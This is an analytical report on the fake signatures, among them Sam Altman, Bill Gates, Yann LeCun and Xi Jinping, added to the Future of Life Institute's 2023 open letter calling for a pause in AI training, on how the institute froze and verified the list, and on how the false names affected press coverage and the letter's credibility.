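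It is harder to believe that FLI tightened its vetting, because Gorrell reported that Altman's name was on the list again after the embargo ended, when the letter was spreading on Twitter. He is the only source for this, and he could have seen an out-of-date copy of the page. But if he was right, somebody resubmitted the name of OpenAI's chief executive within about a day of FLI deleting it, and it went straight back up. Even a rule that held back names FLI had already deleted would have stopped that.

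Altman's second entry did not last long either. Birdwatch Archive (2023), a collection of notes that Twitter users write to correct misleading posts, includes one in which a user wrote at 4:40 p.m. Eastern time on 29 March that FLI had removed false signatures from Gates, Altman, Xi, LeCun and Ligma. If the user had checked the list that afternoon, the entry lasted less than seventeen hours.

Altman later said the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", which makes it unlikely that he had secretly come to support it. Fortune mentioned the remark when he signed the statement on extinction risk that May.

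Gates gave his own view in an interview with Reuters on Monday 3 April, which Citizen Digital reprinted as *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won't 'solve challenges'*. He said he did not think "asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges". He found it hard to see how a pause could work globally, and thought it better to focus on how to use the technology well. FLI had asked all the key actors to pause, so Gates presumably doubted that they would. On 5 April, Pringle (2023) reported for Fortune, in *'It won't solve the challenges'*, that Gates had rejected the plan.

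Together with Aguirre's statement, this leaves little doubt that Gates had not signed, though it is not proof, because a person can reject most of a letter and still sign it, as Vardi did. The false signature badly misrepresented Gates. For part of a day, it put him near the top of a list of people calling for a pause that he thought would not work.

### LeCun

Yann LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Bengio, whose genuine signature headed the list. His name would have seemed believable to someone who knew only this about him, but people who followed the debate knew that he had spent years dismissing fears of uncontrollable AI.

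LeCun denied on Twitter that he had signed the letter and said he disagreed with its premise. He posted the denial an hour before the letter's embargo ended, although news reports tend to place it after the release. Twitter builds the time of posting into each post's identification number, and the number of LeCun's post, which appears in a user's note in Birdwatch Archive, corresponds to 10:55 p.m. Eastern time on 28 March.

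FLI removed LeCun's name soon after somebody added it. A LessWrong reader who had been watching the list wrote that LeCun was on it "briefly" and was already gone, but gave no times. Nobody seems to have recorded his position on the list.

### Xi Jinping, Rahul Ligma and Ja Rule

A reader copied Xi Jinping's entry into the LessWrong discussion. It gave his affiliation as the "Poeple's Republic of China" and his position as "Chairman of the CCP", followed by the Order of the Golden Eagle, the Order of Saint Andrew and the Grand Cordon of the Order of Leopold. Xi does hold these honours, which are from Kazakhstan, Russia and Belgium. But the Chinese Communist Party abolished the post of chairman in 1982, and Xi's title is general secretary.

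The reader who copied Xi Jinping's entry said he heavily doubted it. Another reader agreed that the spelling "Poeple" called the signature into question. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, which summarised a report in The Guardian, listed Xi with LeCun among people who had never agreed to the letter.

The entry was probably still on the list after midnight, because the reader found it while discussing a post that seems to have gone up only when the embargo ended. It was gone by 4:40 that afternoon, if the Twitter note was accurate.

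That note is also the only trace of Rahul Ligma's entry on the list. In October 2022, just after Musk bought Twitter, two men stood outside its San Francisco headquarters with cardboard boxes and told reporters they were engineers the company had just fired. One called himself Rahul Ligma, after a crude internet joke. Several news organisations reported the interviews as genuine. FLI's system accepted a signature from a person who does not exist, though it wasn't a false signature in the strict sense, since nobody's name was misused and the man who invented Ligma could have submitted it himself.

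Ja Rule's name appeared later than Altman's and Gates's. Gorrell wrote that the rapper "seems to have appeared" at the top of the list on the day he was writing, apparently 29 March. Neither Ja Rule nor FLI seems to have commented publicly on the entry, so the reason to think it false is that he was an unlikely signatory. Gorrell took it for a reference to a routine in which the comedian Dave Chappelle mocked a television channel for seeking Ja Rule's opinion after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Chappelle's point was that nobody in a crisis needs to know what a rapper thinks. If Gorrell was right, the joke was aimed at the letter as much as at its form, because FLI was also asking the public to care which celebrities were worried.

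Gorrell does not say how long Ja Rule's name stayed on the public list. By the time Gorrell finished his article, FLI had stopped adding names to the list.

### FLI's explanation

On 31 March, FLI wrote on its questions-and-answers page that it had faced "some verification challenges" because people shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended. It said that some individuals were "incorrectly and maliciously added" to the list before FLI was ready to publish widely, but did not name them.

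Whether this is right depends on what happened within about a day.

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 March, before the embargo ends | Altman and Gates are at the top of the list; FLI later removes both |
| 28 March, 10:55 p.m. | LeCun says on Twitter that he did not sign |
| 29 March, midnight | The embargo ends |
| 29 March, 6:01 a.m. | A reader mentions that the form now includes an email check |
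| 29 March, exact times unknown | Altman's name returns; Ja Rule appears at the top |
| 29 March, 4:40 p.m. | A Twitter user lists five false names that FLI has removed |

FLI's account fits the false entries for Gates and LeCun, and the first one for Altman. All three were on the list before midnight, when almost nobody should have known the page existed, and an early leak is the obvious explanation for how pranksters found it.

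A leak does not explain the return of Altman's name or the appearance of Ja Rule's. The embargo was over by then and news reports were sending people to the page, so whoever submitted those names could have found the form without a leak. FLI also knew about the problem, and Aguirre had told a journalist that it had already tightened its checks. Xi's entry is a less certain case, because it could have gone up before midnight and stayed there.

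The leak could still have contributed indirectly. A commenter under Stein-Perlman's EA Forum post wondered whether the signatures went unverified because the broken embargo had caught FLI before it was "fully ready". Perhaps FLI had planned to switch on better checks at midnight, and its staff spent the evening deleting fakes and answering reporters instead. The email check supports this a little, because it was working by 6:01 a.m., which suggests that FLI had done some preparation. However, a web developer can often turn on email confirmation in an hour or two.

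FLI has never said that it had such a plan. Even if it did, the leak brought the trouble forward by no more than a day or so. FLI was about to invite the public to sign a letter with Elon Musk's name on it, and a form that let anyone publish any name was certain to attract pranksters once it became well known. After eight years of collecting signatures, FLI should have expected them. The leak explains how people found the form on 28 March, but not why the form published whatever they typed.

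FLI also has not shown that the false names were added "maliciously". Someone who signed as Sam Altman may have wanted to discredit the letter, embarrass Altman or just make friends laugh. The Ja Rule entry looks like a joke. FLI may have had evidence about motives, such as several false names submitted from one address, but it published none.

### Jokes and plausible impersonations

The false signatures of Xi Jinping and Ja Rule were jokes that nobody was supposed to believe, but those of Altman, Gates and LeCun were plausible enough to fool readers for a while.

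CNN was the news organisation most clearly misled by the false names. Its report, *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause* (Kelly, 2023), originally named Gates and Altman as signatories. CNN later removed the claim and added a correction. No news organisation seems to have made the same mistake about Xi.

A reporter who sees Xi Jinping on a petition, with his country misspelled, will check the name or leave it out. Seeing Bill Gates listed between Musk and Wozniak gives a reporter no particular reason to check, because the letter was supposed to attract prominent people in technology. Reporters also want to mention a signatory like Gates early in the story, so the names most worth faking were the ones a hurried journalist was most likely to repeat.

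Altman's signature would have been astonishing, but it was plausible. OpenAI had already said that developers might one day need to limit the growth of computing power, and a reader could have imagined Altman deciding that the day had come. Neither he nor Gates had signed the pause letter, but two months later both signed the statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

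CNN had taken Altman for a real signatory, but The Verge gave him as its example of a name that somebody had added as a joke, because he was partly responsible for the race the letter was meant to stop. The Verge's report, which survives in Techyes' *Elon Musk and top AI researchers call for pause*, advised readers to treat new names with caution. Whether a false name is an obvious joke therefore depends partly on the reader. Rahul Ligma is an even better example, since reporters had already fallen for that name once.

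The embargo probably made things worse for journalists. It let them prepare their stories in advance, but the list of signatories kept changing while they did. A reporter could copy the top names on the afternoon of 28 March, write the story that evening and publish it the next day with two names that FLI had since deleted. CNN's mistake may have happened this way, since its story is from 29 March and there is no sign that Gates's name returned to the list after FLI removed it.

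Because FLI deleted names silently, readers could also mistake a false signature for a withdrawn one. Perrigo reported that Altman's name had disappeared but not why, so a reader could have concluded that Altman signed and then backed out under pressure. Kelly's correction allows the same mistake, because it says that the two men "were initially listed as signatories" and that FLI later removed their names, but not that the signatures were fake. A short public note from FLI naming the false entries would have prevented this confusion. FLI told Gorrell about two of them by email, but the explanation it published on 31 March named none.

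Corrections by other people were slow to reach readers. The Twitter note from 29 March was attached to a post made at 4:23 that afternoon, more than sixteen hours after the embargo ended. The post apparently still presented Gates as a signatory. Twitter shows such notes to the public only after enough users with differing views have rated them helpful. This one still needed more ratings in the early hours of 30 March, so most people who saw the post on 29 March would not have seen the correction.

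Obvious jokes do less harm of this kind and can even be useful. Anyone who saw Xi Jinping's name on the list learned that nobody was checking it, and could then doubt that Gates had signed. If all the false names had been believable, people might have trusted the list for longer.

### Who did it, and how many there were

Nobody has publicly admitted to submitting any of the names, and FLI has not identified anyone. One person could have submitted them all, or six people could have acted separately. The entries differ a good deal in style. For example, Xi's honours took some research, while Altman's name needed none. But this is weak evidence that several people were involved, since one person can easily make several kinds of joke.

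The number of false signatures is just as uncertain. FLI wrote of "some individuals", the Twitter user of "several" signatures and Vice of "a number". The six known names account for seven entries if Altman's name reappeared through a new submission. That is a minimum, and the true figure could be far higher, because almost all the exposed names belong to people so famous that strangers noticed them. LeCun could also deny signing to a huge following. If a student had added a disliked professor, or someone had added a former boss as a joke, the entry would have looked like many others on the list.

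According to Perrigo, the list had more than 1,000 names on it by the time the embargo ended. At least four people were listed as Google employees, including three from DeepMind. Their signatures were notable because, if real, they meant that employees of a leading AI company were criticising their own industry. Most readers had never heard of these people and could not have told whether the entries were genuine.

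## How FLI froze the list, checked names and counted signatures

On 29 March 2023 FLI stopped showing new names under the letter but kept the sign-up form open. New names went into a queue and appeared only after FLI had checked them.

### The freeze

FLI announced the change on the letter's page in a notice that Gorrell copied into his article. Under the heading "Signatories list paused due to high demand", FLI wrote that it was "still collecting signatures but pausing their appearance on the letter" until its vetting could catch up. It added that the signatures near the top were "all independently and directly verified".

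FLI still wanted signatures, although the heading on its own suggests that it had closed the letter to new ones. Akhil asked the newsletter's subscribers to add their names, and the letter's page still has a sign-up form more than three years later. But some readers saw only the heading. Somebody posted the letter and list to a Google Groups mailing list with those words above the names and no explanation.

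FLI's notice blamed the delay on "high demand" and did not mention false names. Demand was high, but that would delay the display of names only if someone had to check them first, and FLI had tightened its checks because of the fakes. Two days later, FLI acknowledged on its questions-and-answers page that some names on the list had been false.

The freeze probably began early on 29 March. *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that over 1,100 people had signed by the night of Tuesday 28 March. Gorrell still saw a total of just over 1,100 when he finished his article, apparently the next day. The letter had become international news in between, so the total would have jumped if FLI had kept showing every new name. But FLI cannot have frozen the list before midnight, because Altman's name came back after the embargo ended.

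FLI did not freeze the list completely, and apparently added names in batches as it checked them. On the morning of 30 March, Mathews (2023) reported in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam* that FLI was still vetting new signatures. The article gave the total as more than 1,300 in the text and more than 1,200 in a photo caption. By 31 March, Reuters counted more than 1,800.

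### The added checks

By about six in the morning on 29 March, FLI had added email confirmation to the form, but someone with a spare email account could still sign under any name.

Email confirmation also did not verify names already on the list unless FLI wrote to those people, and it has not said whether it did. *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) reported on 29 March that FLI had removed the false signatures of Altman, Gates and others, but that "John Wick, The Continental, Massage therapist" was still listed. John Wick is a film assassin played by Keanu Reeves, and the Continental is a hotel for assassins in the films. Whoever added him may have done so before FLI introduced email confirmation, or may have confirmed the signature from their own email account.

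At least seven names appear twice in the copy on Google Groups, which somebody made while the freeze notice was up. A few may be different people with the same name, but most look like people who signed again to add a job or a university. One student is on two consecutive lines, first with no details and then with a university and a degree. FLI evidently had not yet filtered duplicates out of the names it was showing.

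One of the seven is Craig Peters, the chief executive of Getty Images. A blog's numbered copy of the list, *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), has him 13th as "CEO, Getty Images" and 68th as "Getty Images, CEO". Most of the first 15 entries put the job before the employer, while entries further down usually put the employer first, which was presumably the order on the form. Somebody at FLI probably typed Peters's name in near the top and forgot to delete the original entry. If so, FLI was by then arranging the most prominent names by hand.

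FLI was also still changing the part of the list it displayed. At least two entries around 60th place in the blog's copy, from employees of Meta and the drug company Sandoz, are missing from the Google Groups copy. It is unclear which copy is older, so FLI may have added or removed them.

At some point FLI also put an email address on the page for people who thought it had listed them by mistake.

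### Which names FLI had verified

Motherboard, Vice's technology section, reported a much stronger assurance than the one in FLI's notice. It said FLI had confirmed that all signatories were "independently verified through direct communication", which would mean that someone had contacted every person on the list.

The assurance cannot have been true of everyone who had signed. Motherboard put the number of signatories at more than 30,000 and, right after the assurance, reported that FLI had paused the display of names while it verified each one. FLI would not have needed to do this if it had already verified everyone. The assurance was not true of everyone on the visible list either, because the list included John Wick, a fictional character with whom FLI could not have communicated directly.

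Motherboard may have applied a narrower answer from FLI too broadly. The phrase "independently verified through direct communication" is very close to the wording of FLI's notice, which covered only the names near the top. In Motherboard's article, the phrase also comes right after a passage on notable signatories and people who worked at Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so FLI may have been vouching only for them. Or somebody at FLI may have claimed too much.

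In its own publications, FLI vouched only for the names at the top of the list. It wrote on its questions-and-answers page that it had improved its process and that "all signatories that appear on top of the list are genuine". FLI still treats direct contact with signatories as an extra check, and names can appear without the "verified" mark on its signatories pages, including the one for the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016).

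Good evidence supports the promise about the top names. Gorrell reported that Krystal Hu, a Reuters journalist, had confirmed the signatures of Musk and Mostaque, and that Tegmark had vouched for Bengio and Harari. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) contained statements about the letter from eight prominent signatories, including Bengio, Russell, Wozniak and Harari. All eight are among the first 28 names in the blog's copy. With Musk and Mostaque, that makes ten of the 28, and another four are founders or staff of FLI.

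Many signatures further down the list were genuine too. Several signatories who told Struckman and Kupiec why they signed appear well below the famous names. Winfield is 115th in the blog's copy and Rosman is 233rd.

But FLI never said where the top of the list ended, so readers could not tell whether the promise covered, for example, the 50th name. Peters's second entry suggests that close checking had stopped before 68th place, since a person verifying each signature would probably have noticed the repeated name.

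### How long checking takes

FLI has not said how many people checked names or how long they spent on each one, so the following figures are only an illustration. Suppose a check takes two minutes, enough time to read an entry and look for the person on an employer's website.

| Names to check | Time at two minutes each | One person working 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 most prominent | about 33 hours | less than a week |
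| 50,000 | about 1,670 hours | about ten months |

Ten people could check all 50,000 names in about a month. Verifying each name directly would take longer. At ten minutes a name, the 1,000 prominent names would take about 167 hours and the full 50,000 more than 8,300 hours.

It made sense for FLI to check the prominent names first, because journalists were most likely to repeat them. Freezing the list was also sensible, because it gave FLI time to check the other names without turning away people who wanted to sign.

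The same arithmetic makes what happened before the freeze harder to excuse. The list had little more than 1,000 names when the embargo ended. At two minutes each, six people could have checked them all in a working day. FLI had privately invited hundreds of people and could have recognised most of their names from its own correspondence. Some of the others may have signed only in the last few hours, but FLI could have held their names back until the morning.

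### What the totals count

For the first few days, most journalists seem to have reported the number of visible names, which was soon a small part of the number submitted. Akhil's newsletter mentioned "over 30,000 other concerned individuals", and its page is dated 31 March, the day Reuters counted 1,800. If both figures are right, FLI was showing about 6% of its signatures.

The newsletter's date is unreliable, though. The issue after Akhil's has the same date but recommends Fridman's *Max Tegmark* (2023), a podcast interview from 13 April. Still, 30,000 signatures by the end of March is plausible. Akhil included no news from April, and Vice, which reported the same total, said the 29 March press conference took place "on Wednesday", as a reporter would in the same week.

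FLI wrote on its questions-and-answers page that over 1,800 CEOs and over 1,500 professors had signed. The number of CEOs happens to match Reuters' total for all signatures, so a reader could wrongly conclude that nearly everyone on the list ran a company. CEOs and professors together come to about 3,300, so FLI was probably including people whose names it had not yet displayed. It also warned that it would keep updating the page, so the figures may date from after 31 March. They depend on what people typed into the form, and two of the first 225 entries in the blog's copy give the signer's position as "CEO" without naming a company.

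Struckman and Kupiec gave the highest total, over 50,000 signatures in fewer than two months, but cited no separate source for it. FLI's press release of September 2023 gave a lower figure of more than 30,000 signatories, as did Aguirre (2024) in *The Pause Letter*, on what he called the letter's first anniversary.

| Date | Total | Source | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2023 | over 1,100 | Daily Nous | names on display |
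| 29 March 2023 | over 1,100 | Fortune | names on display |
| 30 March 2023 | over 1,300 | Mathews | names on display |
| 31 March 2023 | over 1,800 | Reuters | names on display |
| About 31 March 2023 | over 30,000 | Akhil | signatures submitted |
| May 2023 | over 50,000 | Struckman and Kupiec | signatures submitted |
| September 2023 | over 30,000 | Future of Life Institute | signatures that passed FLI's checks |
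| March 2024 | over 30,000 | Aguirre | signatures that passed FLI's checks |
| February 2026 | 33,705 | a copy of the letter's page | signatures that passed FLI's checks |
| After 24 March 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute | signatures that passed FLI's checks |

The last column is partly guesswork, because FLI has never said what it counts. But an organisation that wants publicity for a letter will normally use the biggest number it can defend. If FLI preferred 30,000 to 50,000, the most likely reason is that about 50,000 people had filled in the form and only about 30,000 of those signatures had passed the checks. In that case, "over 30,000" referred in March 2023 to signatures that FLI had mostly not checked yet, and by September to signatures it had accepted.

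The students may also have made a mistake. They were careless about some dates, and they could have misread a counter or repeated a number from somewhere else.

### Two gaps in the figures

The signature total on the letter's page seems to have fallen recently. A copy of the page from February 2026 shows 33,705 signatures, but the page now shows 31,810, which is 1,895 fewer. People can still sign, so the total should rise unless FLI removes names, and it may have deleted duplicates or doubtful entries in a late clean-up. However, another FLI page already had the lower figure that February, so the copy with 33,705 may just be out of date. FLI does not seem to have explained the difference.

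The gap between the students' figure of 50,000 and the 31,810 signatures now on the page is bigger, at 18,190, or about 36%. The missing signatures were not necessarily all fake. A signature could also drop out because the signer never clicked the link in the confirmation email, signed twice, later withdrew or was still waiting to be checked.

Unconfirmed emails alone could explain much of the gap. If one person in four had ignored the confirmation message, FLI would have lost 12,500 of the 50,000 signatures without finding any fakes. The freeze may also have added duplicates. Someone who signed on 30 March and could not find their name the next day might have assumed the form had failed, and signed again.

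The share of signatures that dropped out could also be higher than 36%. The form has stayed open since the students wrote their paper, so the 31,810 may include people who signed later. If 2,000 of them did, FLI would have dropped about 20,000 of the original 50,000. Outsiders would need FLI to publish how many signatures it rejected, and why, to estimate how many were false.

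## What the false names did to the letter's credibility

News reports, forum discussions and a few remarks by people who work in AI suggest that the false names did real but limited damage to the letter's credibility. Some AI workers and forum readers distrusted the list from the first day, but most of the main news reports mentioned the fakes briefly or not at all. Even a full list of the signatures FLI rejected would not show how far the false names made people doubt the genuine ones.

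### How news reports treated the false names

On 29 March most reporters led with what the letter asked for and who supported it. Perrigo told Time's readers only in his fourth paragraph that Altman's name had appeared on the list and then disappeared. The Verge's reporter, whose article is still available at Techyes, covered the joke names in half a sentence.

Some other reports did not mention the false names. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023), published in Fortune, left them out even after a same-day update added comments from the AI company Anthropic and three critics of the letter. The BBC published several versions of *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training*. The first two do not mention the false names, and neither does a fuller one with an interview with Russell and criticism from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist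 at Princeton.

In the Reuters article *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*, Narayan, Hu and colleagues reported that Altman had not signed, citing an FLI spokesperson. They did not say that somebody else had signed for him, so readers would have taken this as an ordinary remark about who was missing. Semafor was similarly indirect, calling several people "apparent signatories" without explaining the doubt.

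Two reports a few days later gave the false names much more prominence. Vice listed them in its second sentence, between signatories who had second thoughts and researchers who disagreed with the letter. The Guardian did much the same in its opening sentence.

| Date in 2023 | Report | Did it mention false names? | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March | Time (Perrigo) | Yes, Altman | Body |
| 29 March | The Verge (copy at Techyes) | Yes, Altman | Body |
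| 29 March | Fortune (Kahn) | No | Absent |
| 29 March | Reuters (Narayan and colleagues) | No, but it said Altman had not signed | Absent |
| 29 March | BBC | No | Absent |
| 31 March | Reuters, on the researchers the letter cited | No | Absent |
| About 31 March | Motherboard (Vice) | Yes, Altman, Xi and LeCun | Opening |
| 1 April | The Guardian | Yes, Xi and LeCun | Opening |

Eight reports are too few to prove much, but the change has a simple explanation. On the first day, the news was that Musk and Bengio wanted a pause, and a reporter who had checked those names could leave out the false ones without misleading anyone. CNN had not checked well enough and had to correct a report that named Gates and Altman as supporters. By the end of the week, reporters were writing about the argument the demand had started, and the false signatures were an obvious detail to include.

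Other outlets then repeated The Guardian's report but emphasized different parts of it. Asia Business Daily put "Fake Signatures" in its headline. The headline of PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* focused on the researchers who objected to how the letter cited them.

There is no good evidence that anyone left the list because of the false names. *Letter signed by Elon Musk & others demanding pause on AI research* (2023), published by the Indian news site Republic World on 2 April, wrongly said that several people had withdrawn their support after learning that some signatures might not be authentic. The Guardian had mentioned fake signatories and withdrawals side by side, without saying that one caused the other. WIRED linked the only withdrawal by a named person, Ken Holstein's, to the letter's demands.

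Some of the letter's critics paid little attention to the false names. *Elon Musk wants to pause AI?* (2023), a column in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, set aside "some strange inconsistencies with the signatories" in half a sentence before calling the letter itself odd. A round-up of criticism that The Star had published the day before, *Elon Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics* (2023), opened with the complaints that the letter exaggerated what AI could do and misrepresented an academic paper.

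### Evidence of serious damage

Gorrell gives the most direct evidence of how the false names affected the letter's credibility. Several people who work in AI told him privately that they were "shocked" to see some of the names. They thought the list was "basically impossible to vet" and "didn't trust any of it".

Gorrell did not name these people or say how many there were. He spoke to them around 29 March, when the problem was at its worst, and they may have changed their minds once FLI froze the list. But they belonged to the group whose opinion mattered most, because only a few companies could carry out the pause, and for that to happen their staff would have to take the request seriously.

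The known false names made up at most seven of the roughly 1,100 entries on the list when the embargo ended, or about 0.6%, so on the numbers alone it was an overreaction to distrust the whole list. But suppose a journalist would have considered 20 of the names worth printing, including the false entries for Altman, Gates and LeCun. Then 15% of the names most likely to influence readers would have been false. Someone who saw the list on the night of 28 March had good reason to doubt any celebrity on it until they found other evidence.

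For a short time, a false name could also make the letter look stronger than it was. A commenter on one discussion forum listed Altman among the signatories and picked out those who could train a system more powerful than GPT-4 in the next few months. The commenter thought that all of them except Altman "only barely" qualified. Altman's signature, the one that seemed to bring in a company able to do what the letter asked, was false. A reader who had accepted the commenter's analysis would have had to lower their estimate of the letter a good deal after learning this.

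Several LessWrong readers were angry with FLI, including some who shared its worries about AI. One pointed out that deleting LeCun's name quickly had not helped much, because LeCun had already heard about it and "the reputational damage still mostly occurred". Another called the whole thing "a bit of a self-defeating exercise". A third, who expected the letter to antagonise the people building more capable models, thought that accepting names without checking them would "probably amplify the negative response".

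FLI had little chance of winning LeCun's support anyway, so the harm came from what he told other people. An hour before FLI meant to announce the letter, his denial gave a large audience, including many AI researchers, a simple reason to distrust the list.

According to another LessWrong comment, the letter's real benefit would be a headline saying that industry leaders agreed, not the pause. If so, FLI was relying on its signatories' names even more than on its argument, and doubts about the names threatened its main aim. One reader estimated that checking prominent people's emails would have delayed their names by 6 to 48 hours. The check would have let readers trust that the names were real.

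The false names also led FLI to freeze the list, which kept many genuine supporters from appearing on it. For a few days, when the most people were reading about the letter, it looked less popular than it was.

After that, the false signatures became part of a broader story about a badly run campaign. Vice called the letter "a Huge Mess" in its headline and cited the false signatures alongside real signatories' reservations. Those reservations had nothing to do with the sign-up form, but readers who saw both in the same sentence could easily conclude that nobody fully supported the letter.

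### Evidence that the damage was small

The most important genuine signatures were soon beyond doubt. Gorrell reported that Reuters had confirmed Musk's and Mostaque's. Tegmark vouched for Bengio's and Harari's, but his word is weaker evidence because he ran the organisation that had just published the false names. Bengio's appearance at FLI's press conference on 29 March removed any doubt about his signature.

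Other signatories explained their views to reporters, so readers who doubted the list could still believe that these people supported the letter. Gary Marcus told Perrigo that if the companies would not take the risks seriously enough, it was important "for the rest of us to speak up". Simeon Campos, who runs the AI safety start-up SaferAI, told him that nobody could manage the risks of a system whose own inventors did not know what it could do. Russell told the BBC that sensible precautions were "a small price to pay".

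The letter made the news despite the false names. A LessWrong reader noted that it was the first headline on BBC Radio 4's six o'clock news, apparently on 29 March, about fourteen hours after LeCun's denial. It was second at ten o'clock, behind King Charles's visit to Germany, and first again at midnight.

Many people who knew about the problem supported the letter anyway. Under Stein-Perlman's EA Forum post, a commenter called JWS sympathised with objections to the details, "most especially the fact that signatures were unverified", but on balance backed FLI's decision to release the letter, mainly in the hope that the US government would step in and slow the race. Tristan Williams wrote that at worst the letter seemed "mistimed and with technical issues". On LessWrong, one reader agreed that FLI had been wrong not to check signatures from the start, but thought it had "course-corrected"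 by freezing the list.

Zvi, who wrote one of the longest early assessments of the letter, mentioned the fake signatures in only one sentence. He sorted the arguments against the letter into reasonable and weak ones, and none of the seven reasonable ones was about signatures. The weak ones included the argument that people should oppose the letter's ideas because its organisers "didn't execute well". He thought the important question was whether the ideas were right, "not who is saying what".

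That is a good reply to someone who had studied the issue as closely as Zvi had, but it works less well for the many readers who could not judge the ideas themselves and used the names as a guide. Zvi and the forum commenters were also worried about advanced AI before the letter came out, so they are a poor sample of the people FLI hoped to persuade.

Some opponents did not doubt the main signatures. Jim Samuel, an academic at Rutgers University, posted *Response to the March 2023 'Pause Giant AI Experiments'* (Samuel, 2023) on the day the embargo ended. He remarked that anyone could apparently sign the letter. But he was surprised that "exceptionally intelligent persons" such as Bengio and Russell had signed, so he must have believed their signatures were real.

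People kept signing, and the total soon passed 30,000, so the false names clearly did not stop the campaign. But the growth is weak evidence that they did no harm, because the letter was becoming international news at the same time. More people might have signed if the list had been clean, or the number might have been the same. The total would not include a researcher who saw Altman's name disappear from the list and decided not to sign.

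The false names probably did little damage to the letter's standing with the general public. News reports rarely dwelt on them in the first two days, when attention was highest, and the best-known supporters were real. The damage may have been greater among AI researchers, who were more likely to follow LeCun, to know that Altman's signature was odd, and to discuss it with each other. But the direct evidence for this is a handful of anonymous remarks and forum comments.

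### Why nobody can isolate the effect

The letter drew other serious criticism the same week. Four experts whose work it cited told Reuters they were concerned about how it used their research. Critics also questioned whether Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to FLI, was trying to slow down OpenAI for his own benefit.

These criticisms became public at almost the same time as the false names. LeCun denied signing on the night of 28 March, and by the end of the next day Kahn had added attacks on the letter from Narayanan, the linguist Emily Bender and the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng. So if someone thought less of the letter on 1 April than on 29 March, we cannot tell from the dates whether the false names or the other criticisms changed their mind.

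Comparing news reports does not show how much the false names hurt the letter's credibility. The Vice and Guardian reports, which gave the false names the most prominence, also covered other objections at length, so their readers saw both. Readers of the first Reuters report saw neither the false names nor the complaint from researchers whose work the letter cited. If Vice and Guardian readers trusted the letter less than Reuters readers did, either the false names or the other objections could be the cause.

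The criticisms may also have strengthened each other. Someone who already suspected FLI of serving Musk's interests might have read the false names as dishonesty, while a sympathetic reader would have blamed a faulty web form. If so, the effect of the false names on the letter's credibility varied with what else each reader believed about FLI.

An experiment could separate the effect of the false names from that of the other criticisms. Researchers could show the letter and the same genuine signatories to four randomly chosen groups. They would tell the first group nothing more, the second about the false names, the third about the other criticisms, and the fourth about both. Participants would then say how much they trusted the list and whether they supported a pause. The gap between the first two groups would show what the false names did on their own. Comparing it with the gap between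 the third and fourth would show whether the names did more harm in combination with the other criticisms. Nobody seems to have run such a study on the pause letter.

Research on the media from this period covers a much larger subject than the letter. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov et al., 2024) analysed more than 49,000 sentences from 5,846 news articles over a twelve-month period centred on the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the six months after the release, media attention to AI rose about tenfold, and journalists associated AI more closely with dangers and gave more space to experts and political leaders.

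The pause letter falls inside those six months and fits the trend, since it was a warning from experts about danger. But the study compares coverage before and after ChatGPT's release, so it cannot show how much of the change came from the letter, let alone what effect the false names had. It does suggest that the episode faded quickly partly because journalists had so much other AI news to cover that they had little reason to return to a web form FLI had already fixed.

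### How people remember the letter

Within two months, journalists were describing the letter mainly by its real signatories. Someone had faked Altman's signature on it, and a reporter could easily have mentioned this when he signed the statement on extinction risk on 30 May. Fortune instead opened its report by recalling the letter "signed by Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak and a bunch of other tech luminaries". In June, Fortune (2023) reported that Musk had "made waves" by signing and that many people, including the letter's critics, had taken it seriously.

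At least one person who signed the pause letter thought its poor checking was a reason to organise the next statement differently, but did not regret the letter. In a forum comment on a post about the extinction statement, this signatory liked the new text's focus on relevant public figures because it made "rapid verification" easier. The same person thought the pause letter had "genuinely helped the discourse".

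The Guardian's coverage changed most strikingly. At the start of April, it mentioned the fake signatories in the opening sentence of its article. In September, six months after the letter, The Guardian (2023) interviewed Tegmark and introduced the text as a "landmark letter" with more than 30,000 signatories, including Musk and Wozniak. The main failure it described was that the companies had not paused.

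Later coverage of FLI has been similar. In 2025 FLI organised a statement against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. FLI's record of checking signatures was relevant because it was again relying on famous names, among them Prince Harry and Richard Branson. The Decoder wrote that the 2023 letter had "made headlines and sparked debate" but had not affected the pace of the industry.

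Few retrospectives, academic papers or news reports from 2024 to 2026 seem to discuss the false names. Most accounts still online are articles from 2023. Time's website shows that Perrigo's report was modified in November 2025, and the report still includes the sentence about Altman's name disappearing. Techyes's copy of The Verge's article still includes a warning to be careful with new names, years after the Future of Life Institute (FLI) changed its checks. FLI explains on its signatories pages how it now verifies people, but does not mention what happened in 2023.

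## How other open letters checked their signatures

FLI could have kept most of the known false names off the pause letter by reading each entry before publishing it. The organisers of a 2020 petition did this for 7,500 names, about seven times as many as the pause letter had when its embargo ended. The organisers of four other open letters between 2020 and 2026 used different checks, with mixed results.

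### A petition whose organisers read every name

In June 2020 the New York Times was preparing an article about Slate Star Codex, a blog whose author wrote as Scott Alexander. He asked the newspaper not to print his real name, and his supporters started a petition. The post that announced it, *DontDoxScottAlexander.com*, urged readers to sign and to send the petition to prominent people whom the newspaper respected. Early signatories included the investor Paul Graham and the psychologist Steven Pinker. In *Still Alive*, Alexander put the total at 7,500.

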